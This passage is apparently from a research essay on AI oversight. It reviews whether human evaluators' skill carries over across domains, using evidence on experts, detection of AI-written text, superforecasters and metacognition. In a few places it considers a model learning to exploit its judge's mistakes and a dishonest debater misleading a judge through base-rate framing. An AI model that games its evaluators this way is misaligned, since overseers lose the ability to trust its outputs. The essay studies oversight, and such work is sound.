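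GPQA gives strong evidence that average accuracy, $\mu_d$, drops when people answer questions outside their field. The averages don't show whether the physicists who did best in physics also did best among the non-biologists in biology.

### Do experts catch more errors in AI answers?

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated AI systems' answers to scholarly questions. All ten identified some kind of incorrect answer before seeing the researchers' list of error types, and the list did not help them recognize notably more. Five worried that plausible but wrong statements would mislead non-experts. The study had no non-expert group, though *But it sounded confident* (2026) gives some support for this worry. Its lay participants judged accurate medical advice from a chatbot fairly consistently, but they varied much more on inaccurate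 advice, and in some scenarios many of them agreed with it. Because the two studies used different people and different answers, they can't show how large the difference between experts and laypeople is.

Some medical studies compare how experts and non-experts use the same AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners made a diagnosis from images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and then saw an AI suggestion. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, and experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Both differences were barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$). In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis.

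A review of such studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found that AI assistance did not consistently help experts more than non-experts. It improved both groups' performance about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Experts may still be more accurate overall, since people who start with fewer errors have less to gain. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. Distrust protects evaluators from the AI's mistakes but makes them less accurate when the AI is right. Physicians who are used to correcting a weak system may therefore lose accuracy if they keep doubting it as models improve, even if their medical knowledge has not declined.

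### Recognizing AI-written text

People can also become experts on AI outputs, whatever the subject. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to decide whether nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or an AI. Four people who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. This was barely better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones.

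Russell and colleagues first noticed one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who all did well. This was a fair but small test of the prediction that similar users would do well. The frequent users had jobs such as editing and copywriting, so they may also have been more careful readers than the others.

The study gave them no training or feedback. But anyone who writes with a chatbot knows its replies come from an AI, so each reply is a correctly labeled example. Daily use therefore probably met Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

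Russell and colleagues then tested the same five people on articles from a different company's model, paraphrased articles, articles from a more advanced model, and articles that this more advanced model wrote when told to avoid the clues the five said they looked for. Each test had 30 AI articles and 30 human ones. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported shares of AI and human articles that each person flagged.

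| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| Annotator 2 | 98% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Annotator 3 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 48% |
| Annotator 4 | 92% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

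For most of these annotators, the skill carried over well, even to articles designed to defeat it. But Annotator 2 had the best score on GPT-4o and the worst on Claude. Annotator 3 had a perfect score on Claude, then missed 25 of the 30 o1-Pro articles and all 30 of the disguised ones. A company that had tested Annotator 3 only on the first three sets would have had no reason to expect these misses.

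The annotators' written explanations show that Annotator 2 relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, and didn't know which words Claude overused. Annotator 3 came to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. These learned patterns stopped being valid when the model changed, much as a chess master's chunks stop helping on a shuffled board. Other annotators paid attention to how natural the quotations sounded or how the article flowed, and those clues still worked. Because the five annotators relied on different clues, their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300.

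Five people are too few to give reliable cross-domain correlations from the table. Accuracy on GPT-4o correlates at about −0.54 with accuracy on Claude and at about +0.53 with accuracy on disguised o1-Pro, but differences of a few points on 60 articles are mostly luck. The models are also old by now, so the same five people might not be able to recognize text from current ones.

Medical training doesn't seem necessary for recognizing AI-written medical answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a beginner recognized 99% of a chatbot's answers to questions about drug treatment, and an advanced evaluator and an expert recognized all of them. Length alone may have been enough to identify the chatbot's answers, which had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025), physicians recognized only 72%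 of AI answers about radiation oncology. Knowing that an AI wrote an answer also doesn't show whether the answer is right. Experience with AI text would help overseers more directly if it taught them where models tend to make mistakes, but the detection studies didn't test that.

### Is checking easier than knowing?

Checking an answer, perhaps with an argument as a guide, may take much less knowledge than producing one. Kahneman and Klein give an example from a test of creativity. Few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone who hears the answer, "sky", can tell that it is right. They also write that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov found moves that other grandmasters couldn't see but could appreciate once someone had led them through the idea. If AI debaters can lead a human judge through an argument in the same way, the judge's specialized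 knowledge will matter less.

In both examples, however, the checker already has the knowledge the check requires. English speakers know the word "skylight", and a grandmaster who follows Kasparov's idea has spent years learning chess patterns. A beginner might follow each move without knowing whether the final position was winning.

GPQA is harder to reconcile with the objection. The outsiders saw the correct answer alongside three wrong ones and still usually failed to recognize it. But nobody argued for any of the options, so GPQA shows only that seeing the right answer is not enough. The endoscopy study has the same limitation, because it supplied suggested diagnoses without arguments for them. The chess-memory and radiology experiments hardly bear on the objection, since they didn't test whether novices could follow an expert's explanation.

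Even when a check takes no special knowledge, people may not do it. In a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities make this mistake, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. A good debater could point out the sum, which would help anyone who can add, but this kind of help would be less useful for a claim that only a specialist can check.

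If arguments reduce the need for knowledge, they should also make accuracy generalize better. If good arguments halved the specific variance in the earlier example, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, the correlation between subjects would rise from 0.40 to about 0.57. To test this, researchers would need to give the same experts and outsiders hard questions from several fields, with and without arguments. They would then check whether the arguments narrow the gap between experts and outsiders, and whether the same outsiders do best in each field.

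## General judgment skill: evidence from forecasting and visual recognition

Two people who know equally little about a subject may still differ in how well they judge claims about it. One may notice contradictions more often, or be less quick to accept an answer just because it sounds plausible. If such differences hold across subjects, they amount to a general judgment skill, and the non-experts who do best on physics questions should also tend to do best on biology questions. Superforecasters are the people most often credited with a skill like this, and their record encouraged Irving and Askell to hope for "superjudges".

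### Superforecasters on other kinds of judgment

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as the UN General Assembly recognizing a Palestinian state by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year *superforecasters*. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether superforecasters were also good at other kinds of judgment.

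Researchers have distinguished four standards of good judgment. *Correspondence* is how well judgments match what happens, which makes it the standard closest to an evaluator's accuracy. *Coherence* is whether judgments obey logic and the rules of probability. *Consistency* is judging similar cases alike, and *discrimination* is judging different cases differently. Researchers can measure these last two without an answer key, which makes them tempting substitutes for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

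Mellers and colleagues ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates who had never done any forecasting. The second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively. In both surveys, people read statements such as one saying that China was "likely" to seize a disputed reef. They translated the word into a probability and gave the lowest and highest plausible values. The researchers measured consistency by how narrow these ranges were, and discrimination by how far apart the numbers for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" were.

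The other tasks measured coherence. In one, people chose between two medical tests, and the less informative test was more likely to confirm the likelier disease. In another, they could order a scan whose result could not change the treatment. Five problems required Bayes' rule, which gives how likely something is, given new evidence. For example, 10 in 1,000 engine parts are cracked, and a device flags 9 of them, along with 10 of the 990 sound parts. Of the 19 parts it flags, 9 are cracked, so a flagged part has a 47% chance of being cracked.

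| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turned down the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the engine problem | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Solved a similar problem about breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a similar problem about HIV | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Average range for "almost certain" (second survey) | 20 points | 32 points | 39 points |

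Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. But on the Bayesian problems, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were generally about as far off as others who did. More superforecasters apparently knew Bayes' rule or thought to apply it, and people can learn the rule from a textbook. The regular forecasters in the study had worked alone and received no training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in elite teams. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what superforecasters learned in the tournament.

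Group averages are also a poor guide to how well one score predicts another. Across individuals, the correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. At that average, someone one SD above the mean on one measure should be about 0.2 SD above the mean on another. Even this may be slightly too high, because the consistency and discrimination scores came from the same answers. A person who takes "almost certain" to mean 97% does well on discrimination and has little room for a wide range. Excluding the correlations between those two measures, the average is about 0.15.

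But the measures were short, so luck must have weakened the correlations. The coherence score in the first survey was based on three items. If every measure had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.30.

Mellers and colleagues found much higher correlations when they combined each person's laboratory scores and compared the total with whether the person was a superforecaster. The correlation was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, or 0.73 and 0.84 after correcting for unreliability. They concluded that good judgment may be closer to a single skill than psychologists had supposed.

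The corrected figures are hard to trust because the correction used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the parts of a score correlate with one another and treats anything specific to one part as error. That is reasonable if every part measures the same skill, but the study was meant to test whether they do.

The uncorrected figures come from an unusual mix of people, because superforecasters are 2% of a tournament but were half of the first survey. Suppose forecasting accuracy and laboratory scores correlate at 0.30 in an ordinary pool. The top 2% by accuracy are on average 2.4 SDs above the mean, so they would score about 0.7 SDs above the mean in the laboratory. In a sample split evenly between them and other forecasters, the correlation with superforecaster status would be about 0.44, close to the 0.46 in the first survey. A company screening ordinary applicants should expect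 a correlation nearer 0.30.

### How stable forecasting accuracy is

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. In the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe, the score for a yes/no question is

$$B = 2(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who forecasts 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Because some questions are harder than others, researchers often compare each forecaster's score with the average for the same question.

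About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, kept their status from one year to the next, according to the research group AI Impacts. If that status were pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. But the project also put each year's superforecasters into teams with special forums, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Mellers and colleagues report that these teams shared more information and examined their past mistakes more thoroughly than regular teams did. The 70% therefore reflects both individual skill and the benefit of working in these teams.

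Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes another problem that critics have raised. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked more accurate than they were because they picked easy questions and answered shortly before the outcome. The tournament's researchers reply that accurate forecasters must be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts. They may be right, but those skills would be of little use to an evaluator who has to judge whatever outputs the company assigns.

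A mixture of ability, effort and practice set superforecasters apart. They came from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography, and none was an expert in the tournaments' subject matter, which was too broad for anyone to master. They were more intelligent than the average forecaster and more *actively open-minded*, meaning more willing to look for evidence against their own views. They attempted more questions, updated their forecasts more often and made finer distinctions between probabilities. Open-mindedness should also help someone judging a research plan, but frequent updating matters less if the evaluator reads the plan once and gives a verdict.

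Intelligence explained only a modest part of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.23 between accuracy and scores on a test of abstract reasoning, which means the scores account for about 5% of the variance in accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a later tournament.

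Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures for identifying good forecasters and ranked them roughly by how closely they relate to skill. Past accuracy came first and subject expertise last, with agreement with other forecasters, behavior such as updating, and psychological tests in between. AI Impacts also puts past performance at the top of its list, but specifies that it should be "in the same broad domain". A forecasting record is therefore good evidence of how well someone will forecast, but much weaker evidence of whether they can find errors in a proof.

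### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Building such a record is slow. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the original project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein therefore developed a test that takes about an hour. The team reports in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than any in the crowdsourcing studies.

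The test combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks the team could choose from. Some are standard measures of intelligence, such as completing a pattern of shapes or a series of numbers. Others are closer to forecasting. One measures *denominator neglect*, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. Another measures how well people revise a probability as evidence comes in.

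The forecasting questions are about quantities that change over time, such as the annual rise in US food prices. Participants give several values for each one, to show both their best guess and their uncertainty. To compare errors in dollars with errors in percentages, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, divide each by how much the quantity has varied in the past:

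$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{\text{forecast} - \text{outcome}}{\text{historical SD}}$$

If food inflation turns out to be 2% and its historical standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a forecast of 3% is off by half a standard deviation.

The team validated the test by checking whether answers in some weeks predicted accuracy in others. The 1,194 participants in the main study completed a series of surveys. Following a preregistered plan, the team used responses from the second, fourth and sixth surveys to predict the accuracy of forecasts in the first and seventh. This guards against a test that merely fits the answers used to build it.

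The cognitive tasks predicted forecasting accuracy well even without the forecasting questions. Merkle and colleagues found that scores on the full set correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 (50% of the variance) in a pilot with 170 people and at 0.67 (45%) in the main study. In the pilot, a 17-minute selection of tasks had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for a simple average of all the tasks, which took about 103 minutes.

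Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to *base rates* (how often something happens in general) predicted accuracy even among people of similar general intelligence. Both abilities would be useful for overseeing AI. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are flawed, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. An output with the warning sign then has only about an 8% chance of being flawed. An evaluator who ignores the base rate will probably flag far too many sound outputs, whether they are code or medical advice.

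The test identifies poor forecasters better than it identifies excellent ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the cognitive tasks are more informative about people of below-average ability. The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters, but a cutoff at the 75th percentile would have excluded a third of the superforecasters who took it. Some of the strong correlation may also come from inattentive participants, who would do badly on both the tasks and the forecasts.

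The "wide variety of events" covers different subjects, but not fully separate domains, because the task stayed the same. Merkle and colleagues used questions about economics, politics and popular entertainment that laypeople could understand. Each question asked people to predict the future value of a quantity, and they could always go wrong by being overconfident or ignoring the usual rate of change. The accuracy scores also average over all the subjects, so they don't show whether the people who were best at economics were also best at entertainment. Merkle and colleagues summarize each person's ability in a single number for practical reasons, and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

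Candidates who take such a test online can now also get help from an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters, though Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the institute's benchmark measures. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), top human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on the platform Metaculus in May. Even a model somewhat worse than the best humans could raise an average candidate's score.

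### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

If forecasting skill is general, superforecasters should do well even against domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

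The two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 SDs, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 SDs below the median participant.

Domain knowledge may still matter even if superforecasters and experts are equally accurate, because they would also tie if knowledge and general skill mattered equally. For example, if superforecasters gain 5 points from general skill alone and experts gain 5 points from domain knowledge alone, the two groups will tie, and someone with both advantages would beat them by 5 points.

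Although the two groups tied overall, each did better on some subjects. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had considered 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about new technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

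Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On such questions, a cautious person who knows little can do as well as an expert. Expertise matters more on GPQA, because experts wrote its questions to be hard for non-experts.

The tournament also encouraged participants to argue and rewarded persuasive arguments, so superforecasters may have learned some of what the experts knew. If they did, the result is more encouraging for debate than the same result from isolated groups would have been, because it suggests that good generalists can use expert arguments. But comparing final accuracy can't show how much each group learned from the other.

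### A general ability to recognize objects

Visual judgment allows a cleaner test because researchers can invent objects that nobody has seen before, which removes differences in prior knowledge. People who are good at telling apart unfamiliar objects of one kind tend to be good at it with other kinds too. Psychologists call this general object recognition ability *o*. It predicts scores on recognition tests even after accounting for intelligence and visual working memory.

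To measure *o* fully, researchers give people a varied set of tests and use a statistical model to extract what the scores have in common. Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, used a shorter method with two tests. In one, people memorized six "Greebles", invented creature-like objects, and then picked a memorized one out of three. In the other, they saw an invented object for a fraction of a second, followed by a scrambled image and then another object, and said whether the two objects were the same. The second object could differ in size or orientation. The researchers standardized both scores and averaged them. This average correlates at about 0.8 with the estimate from a full set of six tests.

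The two tests use different objects and different formats, so the correlation between them is close to a true test of transfer. It was 0.33 in the first study and 0.26 in the second, or about 0.45 and 0.32 after correcting for the reported reliabilities. These corrected values are similar to the 0.40 assumed in the earlier examples, although recognizing Greebles is very different from judging medical advice.

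Smithson and colleagues then asked whether *o* predicts how well novices can recognize cancerous white blood cells. Participants first saw six cancerous and six healthy cells, all labeled. On each of 60 increasingly difficult trials, they picked the cancerous cell out of three. In the first study, participants received feedback only on the first 10 trials. Among the 80 people in the analysis, *o* correlated just 0.03 with accuracy. Unreliable scores can't explain this, because the blood-cell test had a reliability of 0.93.

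In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned nearly all of the 244 participants to receive feedback on either the first 10 trials or all 60.

| Feedback | People | Average accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with *o* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 trials (first study) | 80 | 64.5% | 0.03 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| First 10 trials (second study) | 122 | 61.5% | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
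| All 60 trials (second study) | 122 | 66.5% | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.43 |

Average accuracy in the second study is for the last 50 trials, where the conditions differed. It was only about 5 points higher with the extra feedback, and the evidence for a difference was inconclusive. The feedback had a clearer effect on which participants did well. The intervals for the correlations overlap, but a direct comparison gave moderate evidence that the correlation was higher with full feedback.

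Smithson and colleagues suspect that people with little feedback stuck to a simple rule, picking the largest cell. This rule gave the right answer on nine of the first ten trials, but on only a third of trials in the second half of the test, no better than guessing. People who kept getting feedback could discover that the rule was failing and start comparing each cell with ones they remembered, which *o* should help with. The experiment was not designed to reveal people's strategies, so this explanation remains a guess.

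### Ability that shows up as faster learning

General ability may therefore make people learn a new domain faster without making them accurate in it from the start. A simple learning curve shows what this would do to measured transfer:

$$A_p(n) = m - (m - A_0)\,e^{-\lambda_p n}$$

Here $A_0$ is everyone's starting accuracy, $m$ is the highest accuracy practice can produce, $n$ is the number of questions answered with feedback, and $\lambda_p$ is how fast person $p$ learns. Suppose everyone starts at 50% and can reach 90%, and one person learns twice as fast as another.

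| Questions with feedback | Slower learner ($\lambda = 0.02$) | Faster learner ($\lambda = 0.04$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 10 | 57% | 63% | 6 points |
| 50 | 75% | 85% | 9 points |
| 200 | 89% | 90% | 1 point |

A company that tested these two people on their first day in a new domain would find no difference in accuracy. It would find a large difference after 50 questions and almost none after 200. A study of transfer could report any of these results, depending on when it measured accuracy. To use this kind of ability, the company would have to choose people who learned quickly in other domains and then train them with feedback in the new one.

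The flower-recognition study by Sun and colleagues offers a little support for this. Estimating how fast each worker learned improved the selection of workers slightly more than adding their records from other domains did, though both gains were tiny.

Training can matter much more than *o*. Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2017), in *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging*, showed people two chest X-rays and asked which of the four lungs had a cancerous nodule. Novices who received feedback on every trial averaged 53%, against 25% for guessing. In pilot work without feedback, novices did no better than chance. Five radiologists and radiology residents averaged 82%, almost three SDs above the novices. Smithson and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.28 between *o* and tumor detection in a related study, after accounting for intelligence. If that correlation held on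 this test, an extra SD of *o* would correspond to about 3 points, roughly a tenth of the gap between novices and professionals.

A small advantage can still add up over thousands of judgments. Smithson and colleagues point out that intelligence predicts performance in many jobs with a correlation of only about 0.33, and employers find that useful. But an advantage in learning speed depends on feedback. Evaluators of open research plans have no correct answers to check their judgments against, so the faster learners among them may judge no better than the others.

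### Feedback and persuasion

The same difficulty limits what we can learn about oversight from forecasting. Forecasters usually find out what happened within months, and superforecasters got the title only after answering many such questions. Their skill is much harder to use on questions that won't resolve for decades. In the existential-risk tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it gave little indication of whose estimates to believe. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy carries over to distant questions, but this result doesn't prove that it fails to. The short-term scores rested on only 38 questions, and the participants were a select group who differed little in accuracy.

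Forecasters also predict events that don't respond to their beliefs. Food prices don't rise because a forecaster tends to underestimate them, whereas a model trained to win a judge's approval may learn which mistakes the judge makes. Unlike a debater assigned the wrong answer, participants in the existential-risk tournament had a reason to argue for what they thought was true, because the tournament rewarded accuracy as well as persuasion. Suppose a judge with excellent forecasting habits starts evaluating a research plan by asking how often plans of that kind succeed. A dishonest debater can describe the plan as belonging to whichever group of past projects has the best record, and the judge's sound reasoning about base rates will then lead to the wrong verdict.

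## Knowing when one's own judgment is right

An evaluator who makes more mistakes in a new domain can still be useful if they can tell which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 code samples, half of them flawed. Each is right 70% of the time and marks half of their verdicts "sure" and the rest "unsure".

| Evaluator | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Right overall |
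|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Ben | 74% | 66% | 70% |

A company can accept the 50 verdicts Ana is sure of and send the other samples to someone else. If it does the same with Ben, it pays for a second opinion on half the samples, and the verdicts it keeps are only 4 points more accurate than his verdicts overall. Ana and Ben would get the same score on a test that only counts right answers.

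### Calibration, overconfidence and efficiency

People are *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they hold with 80% confidence are correct. They are *overconfident* if their confidence is higher than their accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a hypothetical person who is also right 60% of the time, but reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but their ratings distinguish every right answer from every wrong one.

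A common score for confidence ratings favors the first person. It is the average squared gap between confidence $f$ and the result $c$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is half the Brier score from the previous section. It can be written as

$$\overline{(f-c)^2} = \bar c(1-\bar c) + C - R$$

The first term depends only on accuracy. $C$ is the calibration error, and $R$, the *resolution*, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Lower totals are better. The person who always says 60% scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24, and the overconfident one scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. But a company with some gold questions could correct the overconfident person's ratings by reading "80%" as "wrong", while it can't get any information from ratings that never vary.

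How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on how accurate the person is. As Fleming and Lau point out, someone who is purely guessing can't know which guesses are right, because the right ones are flukes. The same person will therefore seem more insightful on an easy task than on a hard one. *Metacognitive efficiency* allows for this:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

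Here $d'$ is the sensitivity to flaws defined earlier, and meta-$d'$ is the sensitivity we would infer from a person's confidence ratings if they had used their evidence perfectly when rating. Suppose Ana and Ben each flag 70% of the flawed samples and 30% of the sound ones, so $d'$ is 1.05 for both. Ana's ratings fit an ideal rater with a sensitivity of 1.00, which gives an efficiency (meta-$d'$/$d'$) of 0.95. Ben's fit an ideal rater with a sensitivity of 0.40, for an efficiency of 0.38. Efficiency can exceed 1, for instance if someone notices a mistake just after answering.

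### Efficiency across tasks

The strongest evidence that efficiency carries over comes from *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 181 students did four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and a test of executive function (the control of attention and working memory) that used strings of letters and numbers. Each task had 40 two-choice questions, and the students rated their confidence after every answer. The table shows how strongly accuracy on one task correlated with accuracy on another, and the same for efficiency, which was estimated both with a hierarchical model and separately for each person.

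| Pair of tasks | Accuracy ($d'$) | Efficiency, hierarchical model (95% interval) | Efficiency, separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word memory and dots | 0.04 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.10 |
| Word memory and knowledge | 0.23 | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.05 |
| Word memory and executive function | 0.16 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.18 |
| Dots and knowledge | −0.08 | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.21 |
| Dots and executive function | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.25 |
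| Knowledge and executive function | 0.25 | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.12 |

In the hierarchical model, five of the six intervals exclude zero. The most surprising pair is dots and knowledge, because accuracy on one did not predict accuracy on the other, but people who knew when they were right about dots also tended to know when they were right about geography or film. The intervals are wide, though, and Mazancieux and colleagues had preregistered a different analysis. They switched because their original measure of insight would have depended on accuracy.

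*Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (Benwell, Mohr and colleagues, 2022) tested a very similar pair of tasks on 473 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and which of two countries had more inhabitants. In this larger sample, accuracy carried over better than efficiency did, with a correlation of 0.26 between the tasks compared with only 0.09 for efficiency.

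### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement may be noise. Benwell and colleagues estimated each person's efficiency separately, from about 140 questions per task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, analyzed data from 70 people tested on six days and found that the reliability of such estimates from one day to the next was only 0.16 with 50 questions, 0.23 with 100 and 0.42 with 400. If the reliability in Benwell and colleagues' study was about 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.36, with an interval from about 0 to 0.7, which covers all the hierarchical model's estimates in the table. The correction is crude, because Benwell and colleagues' participants did both tasks in one session, while Rahnev's figures compare different days.

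Within a single session, Rahnev found that estimates from odd and even questions agreed much better, with correlations above 0.83 once each estimate used 100 questions. Some of the day-to-day variation may therefore be real. In that case, a company that measured an evaluator's efficiency one day would know little about it a few days later.

A hierarchical model can recover a correlation that separate estimates hide. In simulations by Mazancieux and colleagues, the model came closer to the true correlations than separate estimates did with 40 questions per task, but not with 400. The model can't make up for a very small sample of participants, though. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) tested only 24 people. They found a correlation of −0.08 between metacognitive efficiency in judging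 brightness and in remembering words and shapes. Their hierarchical estimate was 0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.83.

Their brain scans are better evidence that confidence is partly specific to the task. They trained a program to recognize high and low confidence from brain activity in one task, then tested it on the other. From activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex, the program could recognize confidence only in the task it was trained on, while a wider network along the midline of the brain carried a confidence signal common to both tasks. However, this shared signal doesn't show that people whose confidence is accurate in one task also have accurate confidence in the other.

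The correlation between tasks also depends on the measure. Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, measured how closely a person's confidence follows their estimated chance of being right. Among 78 students, scores on this measure correlated at 0.40 between general knowledge and picture recognition. In a second experiment, with a word-memory task and a learning task, their measure correlated at 0.37 and meta-$d'$/$d'$ at only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. Their measure may partly reflect how people use the confidence scale, since someone who jumps between 0 and 100 will look imprecise on any task.

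Finally, transfer may depend on the format of the question. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) reports three online experiments with about 95 people each. In all three, people judged clusters of circles by size in a visual task and tried to recognize clusters in a memory task. When people chose between two clusters in both tasks, their efficiency in one task correlated with their efficiency in the other at 0.31. The correlation was 0.07 when the memory task instead involved seeing one cluster and judging whether it had appeared before, and 0.09 when both tasks showed a single cluster. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only on a one-sided test.

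Lee and colleagues suspect that "no" answers in the memory task are the cause, because it is hard to judge how confident to be that something is absent. Evaluators face both formats, since in RLHF they usually pick the better of two outputs, while an auditor looks at one action and decides whether anything is wrong with it. If the result extends to AI outputs, confidence is least likely to carry over when an auditor has found nothing, which is also when the company has to decide whether to let the action go ahead.

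### Evaluators outside their field

The result for dots and knowledge suggests that a programmer who starts judging medical answers could lose accuracy and still know when to say "I can't tell". But efficiency is relative to accuracy, so a judge with low accuracy and high efficiency may be only slightly more accurate when sure than when unsure. If Ana had perfect efficiency but was right about only 55% of medical answers, Ana's sure verdicts would be right 58% of the time and the unsure ones 52%.

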